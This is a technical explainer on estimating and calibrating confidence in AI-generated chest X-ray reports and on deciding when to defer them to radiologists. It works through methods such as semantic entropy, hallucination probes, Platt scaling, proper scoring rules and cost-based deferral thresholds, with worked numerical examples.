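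Sentences in a real report depend on each other. A blurred image makes every statement about it less reliable, and a model that has written "right effusion" in one sentence will probably write "right" again in the next. Dependence doesn't change the average of 0.5 wrong sentences per report, but it changes how the errors are spread across reports. The share of reports with no errors could range from 50%, if no two errors ever fell in the same report, to 95%, if errors always came together and made all ten sentences wrong in 5% of reports.

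A more realistic case lies in between. Say that 90% of images are clear and each sentence about them is right 98% of the time, while 10% are poor and each sentence is right 68% of the time. The average is still 95%, but now

$$0.9\times 0.98^{10}+0.1\times 0.68^{10}\approx 0.74,$$

so 74% of reports have no error. Clustering helps deferral. A score that identifies the poor images can send a tenth of the cases to a radiologist, and 82% of the remaining reports will have no error. A program that gives every sentence 0.95 and multiplies the scores would put all the reports at 0.60.

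### Scoring a report, a sentence or a claim

The decision to release or defer usually concerns the whole report, so a single score for the report is the most convenient. But if that score is an average, it can hide a sentence with low confidence. A report with nine sentences at 0.99 and one at 0.59 has the same average as a report with ten sentences at 0.95. Using the lowest sentence score would send the report with the weak sentence to a radiologist.

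Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Consistency-Based Uncertainty Quantification for Factuality in Radiology Report Generation*, compute both kinds of score from the same samples. The model writes one report to keep and several more for comparison. For the report-level score, the program calculates GREEN between the kept report and each sample, with the sample as the reference, and averages the shortfall from 1. Most sentences in a report are routine, so long reports tend to look alike, and a difference in one finding may barely change this score.

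The sentence-level score uses RadGraph. For each sentence of the draft, the program calculates the share of its entities that are missing from each sampled report and averages the shares. "Small left pleural effusion" has four entities. If seven of ten samples contain all four, two have "No pleural effusion" and one puts the effusion on the right, the uncertainty is

$$\frac{7\times 0+2\times 0.75+1\times 0.25}{10}=0.175.$$

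The calculation leaves out RadGraph's relations and searches the whole sampled report. A sample that puts the effusion on the right but adds "The left lung is clear" would count as a full match, because the word "left" occurs in it. This is a serious flaw in a score that is supposed to catch a wrong side.

One sentence can contain several claims. "Small left effusion, unchanged since yesterday" makes a claim about presence, size, side and change over time, and three of the four may be right. Corbière and colleagues split reports into single findings and grade ten attributes of each, including side, size and certainty. The same language model agreed with radiologists about as well overall when it simply counted the significant errors in one step, but splitting the reports made the verdicts checkable. Radiologists who reviewed the program's decisions on 60 reports confirmed 93.6% of the errors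 it had counted, but kept the "significant" rating for only 75 of 100 errors.

Scoring smaller units also gives a system more options than releasing or deferring the whole text. The system can mark a doubtful sentence for the radiologist, or delete doubtful claims and keep the rest. Some methods delete claims under a statistical guarantee.

### Semantic entropy for a paragraph

Semantic entropy needs a question to which the model can give several answers, and a paragraph doesn't come with one for each claim. Sampling each sentence again doesn't solve this. When Farquhar and colleagues considered it for biographies, the new sentence might describe the person's family where the old one had described their profession. The model would appear uncertain about the facts when it was only uncertain about their order. Their method for longer text avoids this as follows:

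1. A language model splits the passage into separate factual claims.
2. For each claim, it writes six questions that the claim would answer. The questions must not give away the claim's details or allow a yes or no.
3. The original model answers each question three times, in as few words as possible.
4. A program groups the three answers and the original claim by meaning and computes the discrete semantic entropy.
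5. The average over the six questions is the claim's uncertainty.

For the claim that there is a small effusion on the left, one question might be "Where is the fluid?" If all three answers agree with the claim, the entropy is zero. If one answer differs, it is 0.56 nats, and if the claim and the three answers all differ from one another, it is 1.39 nats. A ten-claim report would need 180 short answers, plus the calls to write the questions and compare the answers.

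The grouping is looser than in the method for single questions. Two answers count as the same if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other. A year and a full date in that year would therefore fall into one group, which removes the false alarm in the BSkyB example. If more than half of the answers contain a phrase such as "unknown" or "not available", the program sets the uncertainty to its maximum.

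Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on biographies that GPT-4 wrote of 21 people who had a Wikipedia page but little other coverage. The biographies contained 150 claims, 45 of which the researchers found to be false. Semantic entropy separated true from false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true, and better than a version of P(True). It also gave the highest accuracy among the remaining claims until the most doubtful 20% were removed, after which P(True) was slightly ahead. The researchers say question-writing was the main source of error, because some questions missed the obvious point of the claim. The experiment is small, with only 45 false claims from one model, and it tested facts from memory, whereas a radiology model has to describe an image.

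### Detectors that work while the model writes

A probe can score long text without extra samples. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to flag invented names, dates, citations and similar details. To get training data, they had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web for each detail in thousands of long answers and label it as supported or not. The probe uses the activations at each token to estimate the probability that the token belongs to an invented detail. A detail's score is the highest probability among its tokens.

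On long answers to medical prompts from HealthBench, which the researchers kept out of training, the probe for Llama-3.3-70B reached an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.60 for semantic entropy adapted to long text. Small trainable additions to the model's weights raised the probe's AUROC to 0.91. Probes trained only on short answers scored about 0.10 lower on long text than probes trained on long text. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) replaced the linear probe with a small neural network on a 7-billion-parameter model and got better results in most of its tests.

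A probe with an AUROC of 0.91 still makes many mistakes. With the threshold set to flag 10% of the correct details, the best probe caught 71% of the invented ones on HealthBench. If 10 of 100 details in a text are invented, it would flag about 7 of them, along with 9 correct ones. The labels are also imperfect. In a test with planted errors, the labelling procedure found 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged details.

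Obeso and colleagues list two limitations that matter a great deal in radiology. Their probes detect invented details, so they can miss a false relation between real ones, such as when a report places an effusion on the right but the fluid is on the left. The researchers also did not train the probes to catch text that contradicts material given to the model, as an error in an X-ray report does.

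### Findings the report leaves out

Suppose the patient also has a lung nodule, a small spot that could be cancer, and the draft doesn't mention it. Every sentence in the draft could still be right and have a score of 0.99. Wang and colleagues compute their sentence score from the entities in written sentences, Farquhar and colleagues base their questions on written claims, and a probe reads written tokens, so none of these methods has anything to score for the nodule. Their scores concern precision and don't measure failures of recall such as this missed finding.

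Omissions are too common to ignore. Corbière and colleagues tested ten chest X-ray models on MIMIC-CXR, a large set of hospital X-rays, and found that even the best conveyed only about half of the reports' significant findings without a major error. They also compared missed and unsupported findings with radiologists' error counts on the public set of 200 drafts. The rank correlation was 0.73 for missed findings alone, 0.50 for unsupported findings alone, and 0.79 for both together.

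Deleting doubtful sentences can make this worse. If the model wrote "possible nodule" with low confidence and the system removed the sentence, the remaining text would be more precise, but the doctor would not know about the possible nodule.

Comparing whole reports can reveal some omissions. If four of ten sampled reports mention the nodule and the draft doesn't, GREEN counts a missing finding in those four comparisons, and the report-level uncertainty rises. But if the model overlooks the nodule in every run, the samples agree and the uncertainty stays low. A hospital could also ask the model a fixed list of questions about every image, such as "Is there a nodule?", and score the answers whether or not the draft mentions the subject. This would catch omissions only of listed findings, and only when the model's answers show some doubt.

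## How is a score turned into a probability of being right?

Suppose a hospital asks its model whether each chest X-ray shows fluid around the lungs, and the answers for one patient have a semantic entropy of 0.80. This suggests some doubt, but entropy can exceed 1, so 0.80 isn't a probability. To find out how often answers with this entropy are right, the hospital needs a calibration set of past cases, each with a score and a verdict on whether the answer was right.

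### Converting an entropy of 0.80

The table shows an invented calibration set of 200 X-rays. The model answered the question ten times for each X-ray, and the entropy was calculated from those answers. A radiologist checked the answer the system would have released.

| Entropy | Average entropy | Answers | Right | Share right | Probability from Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (all ten agree) | 0 | 50 | 46 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
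| 0.3–0.7 | 0.5 | 50 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.7–1.1 | 0.9 | 50 | 31 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Above 1.1 | 1.5 | 50 | 18 | 0.36 | 0.35 |

Binning takes the probability from the "share right" column. An entropy of 0.80 falls in the third group, so binning gives the new answer a 62% chance of being right. The method is simple but coarse. When entropy rises from 0.69 to 0.80, the probability drops from 80% to 62%. With 50 answers in the third group, its true share could also easily be anywhere between 49% and 75%.

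Platt scaling fits a smooth S-shaped curve with two parameters to the data:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(As+B)}},$$

where $s$ is the score. The program chooses the $A$ and $B$ that make the observed verdicts most probable. If every answer counts as having its group's average entropy, the result is $A=-1.99$ and $B=2.36$. For an entropy of 0.80, the exponent is $-0.77$ and the probability is 0.68. This is higher than the 0.62 from binning because 0.80 lies towards the lower end of its group, which the curve takes into account. Two parameters need little data, but the curve will be off if the true relationship has a different shape.

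Isotonic regression assumes only that the probability of being right never rises as entropy rises. It starts from small groups of answers and merges neighbouring groups that are in the wrong order. Suppose 15 of 25 answers with an entropy near 0.8 were right (0.60), as were 16 of 25 with an entropy near 1.0 (0.64). The higher-entropy answers did slightly better, probably by chance, so the method merges the two groups and gives both a probability of 31/50, or 0.62.

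Temperature scaling is for scores that are already probabilities, such as P(True). It has one parameter, the temperature $T$:

$$p_T=\frac{p^{1/T}}{p^{1/T}+(1-p)^{1/T}}.$$

With $T=2$, a probability of 0.95 becomes 0.81. Temperatures above 1 pull probabilities towards 0.5, which corrects overconfidence, and temperatures below 1 push them away from it. The temperature that controls how randomly a model writes uses the same arithmetic, but here it changes only the score. A probability of 0.5 stays at 0.5 at any temperature, so the method can't correct that score if answers with it are right only 30% of the time.

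These methods can also predict a graded measure of quality instead of a yes-or-no verdict. Vashurin and colleagues used binning and isotonic regression to do this, and both predicted text quality better than rescaling the scores to lie between 0 and 1. They recommend isotonic regression because binning can reverse the order of two texts, for example when a bin of lower-confidence texts happens to have higher average quality in the calibration set.

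### ECE, the Brier score and AUROC on the same cases

Expected calibration error compares the average confidence with the share right in each bin $B_m$ and weights the gaps by the number of cases:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

For the Platt probabilities in the table, the four gaps are 0.006, 0.003, 0.019 and 0.011, so the ECE is 0.01. A real test would use new cases, because a curve nearly always matches the data used to fit it better than it matches other data.

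The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome $y$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\mathrm{BS}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-y_i)^2.$$

If every answer in a group gets the probability $p$ and a share $a$ of them are right, the group's Brier score is $(p-a)^2+a(1-a)$, where lower is better. The first term is zero when the group is perfectly calibrated. The second is small only if nearly all of the answers are right or nearly all are wrong. The Brier score therefore rewards both calibration and confidence scores that separate right answers from wrong ones.

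The next table compares three scores for the same 200 answers. The overconfident score gives the four groups 0.99, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85, and the constant score gives every answer 0.675, the share of all 200 answers that are right.

| Score | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt probabilities | 0.01 | 0.175 | 0.76 |
| Overconfident score | 0.25 | 0.261 | 0.76 |
| Constant score | 0.00 | 0.219 | 0.50 |

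The constant score has the best ECE but is useless for deferral, because any threshold releases either all the answers or none. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, give the example of a model that always states a confidence of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help identify which answers are wrong. The overconfident score ranks the answers in the same order as the Platt probabilities, so it could defer the same cases with a suitable threshold.

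Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful for deployment than calibration, because it ignores whether confidence scores match how often answers are right. That is reasonable when users see the score next to an answer. For deferral, AUROC matters more, because a calibration set can be used to correct the scores but not a poor ranking of answers.

In *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on questions about medical images. All eight were overconfident, and larger models were no better calibrated. Qwen3-VL was right 56% of the time with 2 billion parameters and 65% with 32 billion, while its average confidence rose from 0.86 to 0.95. The researchers then recalibrated the stated confidence of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on open questions. Platt scaling reduced the average ECE from 0.419 to 0.042, and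 isotonic regression reduced it to 0.035, while the best prompt change reduced it only to 0.356. But the AUROC of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL stayed at 0.710 after either recalibration method.

To improve the ranking, Byun and colleagues had to add information. They had the model answer each question ten times with the original image and ten times with a slightly altered one, and computed a score for how likely the answer was to lack support in the image. They then combined this score with the model's confidence in a two-input Platt curve. On open questions, the same model's AUROC rose from 0.710 to 0.771. The average gain across all models and question types was about 5 percentage points, but results were inconsistent on questions with a fixed set of answers. The method needs 20 extra answers per question but few labelled cases. Using 10 to 25 cases gave most of the benefit, and using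 more than 100 to 200 added little.

### When errors are rare

Suppose a system writes 1,000 answers. It gives 950 of them a perfectly calibrated confidence above 0.9. The other 50 are spread evenly over five lower bins, where the confidence is 0.3 too high in each. The expected calibration error (ECE) is only $0.05\times0.3=0.015$, even though the confidence is badly wrong for the doubtful answers that matter for deferral.

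Strong, Men and Noble (2025), in *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare*, met this problem while developing a system that defers uncertain cases to doctors with written guidance. Their model read reports of spinal MRI scans and estimated the probability of a narrowing at each level of the lower back. About 95% of the labels were negative, so the easy negatives dominated the ECE. Their imbalanced ECE replaces each bin's weight with a mixture of its share of the cases and an equal share for every bin:

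$$\mathrm{ECE}_{\mathrm{Imb}}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left[(1-\gamma)\frac{|B_m|}{n}+\frac{\gamma}{M}\right]\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

Here $\mathrm{acc}$ is the share of positive cases in the bin and $\mathrm{conf}$ is the average predicted probability. Strong and colleagues used ten bins and set $\gamma$ to 0.3. In the example of 1,000 answers, this setting raises the weight of each sparse bin from 0.01 to 0.037 and the total error from 0.015 to 0.056. A classifier that read the activations of their fine-tuned model had an ordinary ECE of 0.01 and an imbalanced ECE of 0.08.

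The new measure has its own weaknesses. Someone has to choose $\gamma$, and the measure gives extra weight to the bins with the least data. In a bin of ten cases, the share that are right can easily be off by 0.15 through chance alone. The choice of bins also affects ordinary calibration error. After Platt scaling, Byun and colleagues' ECE was 0.042 with bins of equal width and 0.100 with bins that hold equal numbers of cases.

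### Rank calibration

Calculating AUROC with a graded measure of quality such as GREEN requires a cut-off that divides good reports from bad ones. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty in Language Models*, found that the choice of cut-off can determine which confidence score looks best. They graded GPT-3.5's answers to trivia questions by their overlap with the reference answers. Sequence probability did worse than the other scores when the cut-off was below 0.2 but best when it was above 0.8.

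They proposed rank calibration, which needs no cut-off. It requires only that texts with higher uncertainty have lower quality on average. Let $U$ be the uncertainty of a random text, $U'$ that of another, and $\mathrm{reg}(u)$ the average quality of texts with uncertainty $u$. The rank-calibration error is

$$\mathrm{RCE}=\mathbb{E}_U\Bigl|\,P\bigl(\mathrm{reg}(U')\ge \mathrm{reg}(U)\bigr)-P(U'\le U)\Bigr|.$$

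For example, take four groups of equal size in order of rising uncertainty, with average qualities of 0.92, 0.62, 0.80 and 0.36. The middle two are in the wrong order. One of the three other groups has lower uncertainty than the second group, but two have higher quality, so the second group's error is 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. The third group also has an error of 1/3, and the first and fourth have none. The average error is 0.17. A score unrelated to quality has an error of 0.5.

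The measure depends only on the order of the scores, so it can compare an entropy with no upper limit to a stated confidence between 0 and 1. Platt scaling and isotonic regression can't lower the error because they don't reorder the scores. Huang and colleagues used binning, which can change the order, and reduced the error of GPT-3.5's semantic entropy from 0.100 to 0.037 on a set of reading questions. Wang and colleagues adopted the measure for radiology reports.

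However, a low rank-calibration error doesn't make a score useful for deferral. If the average qualities of the four groups were 0.69, 0.68, 0.67 and 0.66, the error would be zero, but sending the most doubtful group to a radiologist would barely raise the average quality of the rest. The risk-coverage curve would show this.

### How well models state their confidence in medicine

In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) tested six commercial models on MedMCQA, a collection of multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams. They drew 100 questions from each of 20 specialties. Each model answered a question with an explanation, then was asked in a second prompt to rate its certainty in the answer from 0 to 100.

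| Model | Accuracy | Average ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |

More accurate models weren't necessarily better calibrated. Gemini 2.5 ranked second in accuracy but fifth in calibration because it was overconfident. Calibration varied even more by specialty than by model. Averaged over the models, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.041 for questions about skin and 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, so an overall figure can hide unreliable confidence in a particular subject. Some of the error is probably noise, since even a perfectly calibrated model would rarely have an ECE of exactly zero on 100 questions.

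Boie and colleagues wrongly interpret an ECE of 0.10 as at least one confidently wrong recommendation in ten. A model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.80 and is right 90% of the time also has an ECE of 0.10, but it is underconfident. The study doesn't report AUROC either, so its results don't show how well the scores would work for deferral. A model that is right 91% of the time could get a very low ECE by giving every answer a confidence of 91%, but identical scores wouldn't help anyone choose which answers to defer.

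Good calibration on ordinary questions can also disappear when the questions change. *When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) used 500 questions from the same collection. GPT-5 was right 83% of the time, with an average confidence of 0.81 and an ECE of 0.040. The researchers then replaced the correct option in each question with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-5 chose this option only 19% of the time, but its average confidence fell only to 0.69, and its ECE rose to 0.600. GPT-4o chose it 38% of the time, but gave wrong answers with high confidence 43% of the time, compared with 19% for GPT-5.

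A conversion from scores to probabilities fitted to the ordinary questions would have been badly wrong on the altered ones. The test is somewhat artificial, because the altered question still contained enough information and only the right answer was missing, so a careful doctor might also have hesitated to choose the new option. But with real patients, the right diagnosis may also be missing from the list.

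Token probabilities can be just as misleading when a user takes them for medical probabilities. In *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025) gave two open models the vital signs and laboratory results of 660 hospital patients. They asked the models whether each patient had sepsis, an irregular heartbeat or heart failure, and took the probability of the token for "yes" as the probability of disease. These probabilities all lay between 0.323 and 0.337. Their average AUROC was 0.50, no better than chance, and asking the models for a percentage instead gave 0.51.

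This experiment shows that ECE can be misleading. For sepsis, the token probabilities from Mistral-7B had an ECE of 0.07, slightly better than the 0.09 of a conventional classifier trained on the patients' data. Sepsis was present in 43% of patients, so a nearly constant answer of about 0.33 was not very far from the actual rate. For heart failure, which only 11% had, similar answers gave an ECE of 0.21. The conventional classifier had the better AUROC for all three conditions. Both language models are old, and predicting a disease from laboratory values differs from judging whether a text is right.

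There is little evidence on newer models or on written reports. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the technical reports and model cards of nine model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. *Large language models in healthcare*, a scoping review, finds that only a minority of medical studies report calibration. For radiology explanations written for patients, *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* reports a correlation of at most 0.124 between older models' stated certainty and their accuracy.

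### Training with a proper scoring rule

Developers can also train a model to state a better confidence instead of correcting it afterwards. This needs a reward that is highest on average when the stated confidence equals the true chance of being right. One obvious reward, which gives the model its stated confidence $p$ when it is right and $1-p$ when it is wrong, does not meet this condition. A model with a 70% chance of being right receives 0.58 on average if it states 0.7 and 0.70 if it states 1, so training on this reward would produce overconfidence.

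A proper scoring rule has no such flaw. The Brier score, with its sign reversed so that higher is better, is one example. Another is the logarithmic rule, which pays $\ln p$ for a right answer and $\ln(1-p)$ for a wrong one. If the true chance of being right is $q$, the average reward is

$$q\ln p+(1-q)\ln(1-p),$$

which is highest at $p=q$. With a true chance of 0.7, stating 0.7 earns −0.61 on average, stating 0.9 earns −0.76 and stating 0.99 earns −1.39. The logarithmic rule punishes confident errors much harder than the Brier score, and its penalty for stating 1 and being wrong is infinite.

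Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, compared a Brier reward with a reward based on sampling. For the sampling reward, they computed an entropy from several answers to each training question and used Platt scaling to convert it into a probability of error. The closer Qwen2.5-7B's stated uncertainty was to that probability, the higher its reward. After training, the model could state its uncertainty without the extra samples.

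| Method | ECE, general questions | AUROC, general questions | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.420 | 0.52 | 0.322 | 0.54 |
| No training, with written reasoning | 0.342 | 0.66 | 0.223 | 0.62 |
| Brier reward | 0.157 | 0.83 | 0.333 | 0.67 |
| Converted entropy as target | 0.072 | 0.82 | 0.032 | 0.67 |

Training included no mathematics questions with either reward. When tested on them, the model had the same AUROC with both rewards, but its ECE was ten times higher with the Brier reward. A proper scoring rule guarantees calibration only for a model that earns the highest possible reward, and only on questions like those in training. The experiment used a single model, so the advantage of the entropy target may not hold for other models.

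### ConRad's results

Bani-Harouni and colleagues applied the logarithmic rule to ConRad, their report-writing model that states its confidence from 0 to 10. For a score on the whole report, the reward is

$$R=\lambda\,\bigl[s\ln\hat p+(1-s)\ln(1-\hat p)\bigr],$$

where $\hat p$ is the stated confidence divided by ten, $s$ is the report's GREEN score and $\lambda$ is a scaling factor of 100. The program keeps $\hat p$ slightly away from 0 and 1 to avoid infinite penalties. For each X-ray in training, the model produces several outputs, and the algorithm makes those with higher rewards more likely. It adjusts the model only through the tokens that express confidence, so that the reports themselves stay much the same. Training took one pass over 3,000 examples from MIMIC-CXR.

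Because $s$ is a graded score, the confidence is a prediction of quality. If it is calibrated, reports given a confidence of 0.3 have an average GREEN score of 0.3, which does not mean that 30% of them are free of errors.

| Method | ECE | Correlation with GREEN | Average GREEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, no training | 0.642 | 0.136 | 0.257 |
| Stated confidence, trained to copy GREEN scores | 0.206 | 0.160 | 0.252 |
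| Sequence probability | 0.531 | 0.340 | 0.286 |
| P(True) | 0.399 | 0.166 | 0.287 |
| Agreement between samples | 0.436 | 0.333 | 0.297 |
| Probe on the activations | 0.121 | 0.372 | 0.299 |
| ConRad | 0.106 | 0.431 | 0.252 |

The fall in ECE from 0.642 to 0.106 is less impressive than it looks. ConRad's reports had an average GREEN score of 0.252, so a model that always stated 3 out of 10 would have had an ECE of about 0.05. Platt scaling on the same 3,000 examples could also have reduced the ECE of the other scores in the table, but it was not applied to them. Correlation is the fairer comparison, and ConRad still leads on it. The probe's correlation is close, with overlapping confidence intervals, and the probe leaves the report prompt unchanged. This matters because asking MedGemma to state its confidence lowered the average GREEN score from 0.283 to 0.257, even before any training.

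For the version that scores each sentence, the reward uses a yes-or-no verdict on whether the reference report supports the sentence. Training reduced the ECE from 0.438 to 0.239 and raised the AUROC from 0.558 to 0.633, still not far above chance. The model remained overconfident, even about the few sentences it scored 10 for confidence.

Filtering by this score makes reports more precise but much less complete. When Bani-Harouni and colleagues kept only sentences with a confidence of 10, the average GREEN score of the remaining text fell from 0.262 to 0.097, because the filter also removed many correct findings. They conclude that a system should mark doubtful sentences for a radiologist rather than delete them.

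ConRad's calibration carried over to IU-Xray, a separate collection of chest X-rays not used in its training. Its ECE there was 0.034, compared with 0.310 for MedGemma's untrained confidence. This is encouraging for a hospital whose images differ from the training data, but the researchers report no correlation or AUROC for this test, so we can't tell whether the ranking carried over too.

Three clinicians also rated every sentence in 50 reports on a five-point scale from "reject" to "accept". The researchers compared each report's confidence score with its average rating and with a stricter standard, which a report met only if most raters gave every sentence at least 4.

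| Standard | Confidence score | Correlation | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating | No training | 0.069 | 0.519 | 0.537 |
| Average rating | ConRad | 0.268 | 0.644 | 0.099 |
| Every sentence accepted | No training | −0.036 | 0.489 | 0.842 |
| Every sentence accepted | ConRad | 0.103 | 0.610 | 0.220 |

The stricter standard is closer to what a hospital would need before releasing a report unread. Because the model nearly always overstates its confidence, an ECE of 0.842 implies that at most about eight of the 50 reports met that standard. With so few passing reports, the AUROC of 0.610 could easily be off by 0.1 in either direction.

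ConRad's confidence is off by only about 0.10 when measured against the average rating, but its AUROC is 0.644. A hospital could use such a score to estimate the average quality of a large batch of reports, but it would be a poor way to choose which reports a radiologist should read.

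## When is handing a text to a human worth the cost?

Whether a radiologist should read a generated report depends on the confidence score, how much harm a wrong report would do, what the radiologist's time costs, and how often a report is still wrong after review. A confidence of 0.90 is therefore not enough on its own to decide.

### The cost rule

Let $p$ be the probability that a text is right, $L$ the cost of releasing a wrong one, $c$ the cost of a review and $h$ the chance that an error remains after review. Releasing the text costs $(1-p)L$ on average. Deferring it costs $c+hL$, because the hospital pays for every review and still bears the harm of the errors that remain. Release is at least as cheap when $(1-p)L\le c+hL$, which gives

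$$p\ \ge\ 1-h-\frac{c}{L}.$$

With $L=100$, $c=5$ and $h=0.02$, the threshold is 0.93. It depends on $c$ and $L$ only through their ratio, so both can be measured in money or in minutes. Here one wrong report is as bad as twenty reviews. Reviewing a draft right at the threshold lowers its chance of error from 7% to 2%, so twenty such reviews prevent one error on average and exactly break even.

A less reliable reviewer justifies fewer deferrals. If 10% of reports are still wrong after review, the threshold falls to 0.85. A draft with a 90% chance of being right should go to the first, more reliable reviewer but not to this one, because the reviewed report would be just as likely to be wrong as the draft.

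A fixed $h$ is reasonable when a radiologist writes a new report from the images. When a radiologist edits the draft instead, most of the remaining errors were already in it, so $h$ is higher for low-confidence drafts. If the editor misses a share $m$ of the errors and adds none, then $h=m(1-p)$ and the threshold becomes $1-c/[(1-m)L]$. With the same $c$ and $L$ as before, the threshold is 0.95 for an editor who misses nothing and 0.90 for one who misses half the errors.

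Few hospitals could estimate $L$ directly, but they can calculate the value that a given threshold implies. With $h=0.02$, a threshold of 0.80 implies that a wrong report costs only about five and a half times as much as a review. A hospital that thinks this ratio is too low should raise its threshold.

Under this rule, a hospital may also have to review everything. Even among the sentences with ConRad's highest confidence score, the reference reports supported only 64%, far below 0.93. Releasing those sentences without review would be worthwhile only if a wrong sentence cost less than about three reviews.

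### Chow's rule and errors of different severity

If reviewers never make mistakes, $h=0$ and the threshold is $1-c/L$, or 0.95 in the example. Setting the cost of an error, $L$, to 1 gives the usual modern form of Chow's rule. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the rule doesn't need exact probabilities. If a review costs 0.2, the threshold is 0.8, and cases with probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 are treated the same. The score therefore has to be well calibrated only near the threshold. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) lets the cost of review vary from case to case, which would suit a hospital where a CT scan takes much longer to read than an X-ray.

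The cost of an error varies too. Say that missing a pneumothorax costs 1,000 and a false alarm about one costs 50. With $c=5$ and $h=0.02$, the statement "No pneumothorax" must have at least a 0.975 probability of being correct to be released, while "Pneumothorax" needs only 0.88. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes a method that sets two such thresholds by minimising the total cost. The threshold never rises above $1-h$, here 0.98, however large $L$ becomes. If a draft is more likely to be right than this reviewer's report, a review raises the chance of an error, and the hospital would need a better reviewer or another test.

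A report with several statements needs a sum of expected costs. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Statement in the draft | Probability of being right | Cost if wrong | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pneumothorax | 0.99 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Small left effusion | 0.90 | 20 | 2 |
| Heart mildly enlarged | 0.80 | 5 | 1 |

The total expected cost is 13, so a review by a perfect radiologist at a cost of 5 is worthwhile. Most of the total comes from the statement with the highest confidence. If that statement's probability were 0.999, the total would be 4 and the report could go out without review. A rule based on the lowest sentence score would treat both reports the same, because that score is 0.80 in each.

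### When there aren't enough reviewers

Many departments have a fixed number of radiologists, so the threshold depends on how many reports they can review. If they can review 20% of reports, the system sends them the 20% with the lowest confidence. Of the ten invented reports in the first section, these are I and J, which are both wrong. If the radiologists correct both, the overall error rate falls from 40% to 20%.

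The department can pick the lowest-scoring reports without calibrated scores, but it needs calibration to judge whether reviewing 20% is enough. The next report to review would be H, with a score of 0.55. If that score were calibrated, releasing H would cost 45 on average and reviewing it would cost 7, so one more review would save 38 on average. But if every report had a 97% chance of being right, the department would still review 20% of them, while the cost rule with a threshold of 0.93 would defer none.

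A threshold that defers 20% of reports on average will usually defer between about 12 and 28 out of 100, by chance alone. On busy days a queue forms, and a delayed report can harm a patient too. If the delay costs $w$, the threshold becomes $1-h-(c+w)/L$. A delay that costs 10 lowers the threshold from 0.93 to 0.83.

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) derives the best policy for this situation. In its model, at most one query arrives per round, and the system either releases the language model's answer or adds the query to the experts' queue. The cost of deferral is the review itself plus all the extra waiting it causes, including for later queries. Because the model assumes the experts are always right, the best policy is Chow's rule with a review cost that rises as the queue grows.

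In the main experiments, a wrong answer cost 1, a review 0.25, and each waiting query 0.03 per round. The experts could finish one query in 35% of rounds. Without waiting costs, the confidence threshold below which a query is deferred would be 0.75. With them, the threshold in the last round works out to 0.69 for an empty queue, 0.35 with four queries waiting, and 0.09 with seven. It is even lower in earlier rounds, because a deferral then also delays queries that have yet to arrive.

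Under such a policy, the same report would go to a radiologist in a quiet hour and straight to the treating doctor in a busy one. Selective risk would rise with the workload, which conflicts with any promise of a maximum error rate. The model also assigns the same delay penalty to every waiting query, whereas a hospital would have to move a suspected pneumothorax to the front of the queue.

Saketos and colleagues also let the system learn, while it runs, how accurate the model is at each confidence level. The system gets feedback on an answer only after it defers the query and an expert handles it. If it overestimates accuracy at one confidence level, it will release every answer at that level and get no feedback to correct the estimate. Their algorithm therefore uses a cautious lower estimate of accuracy, so it defers more until it has enough reviews.

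The simulations used two small Qwen3 models, with the agreement among 20 sampled answers as the confidence score. On the medical exam questions of MedMCQA, accuracy hardly varied with agreement when agreement was below 100%, and even when all the answers agreed, the larger model was right only 79% of the time. A policy that treated agreement as the probability of a correct answer had 20 to 65 times the excess cost (the cost above that of a policy that knew the true accuracies) of the best learning version. Taking the queue into account made a large difference when reviews piled up, but none when the experts finished each query before the next arrived.

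### Sending cases where the human does better

A threshold on the model's confidence selects the cases where the model is weak, but some of these are hard for humans too. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of being right about a clear X-ray and a radiologist has a 99% chance. On a blurred X-ray, the model has a 60% chance and the radiologist 62%. The model is less sure about the blurred X-ray, but review reduces the chance of an error by only 2 percentage points on that one, compared with 19 on the clear one. If a review costs 5 and an error costs 100, only the clear X-ray is worth deferring.

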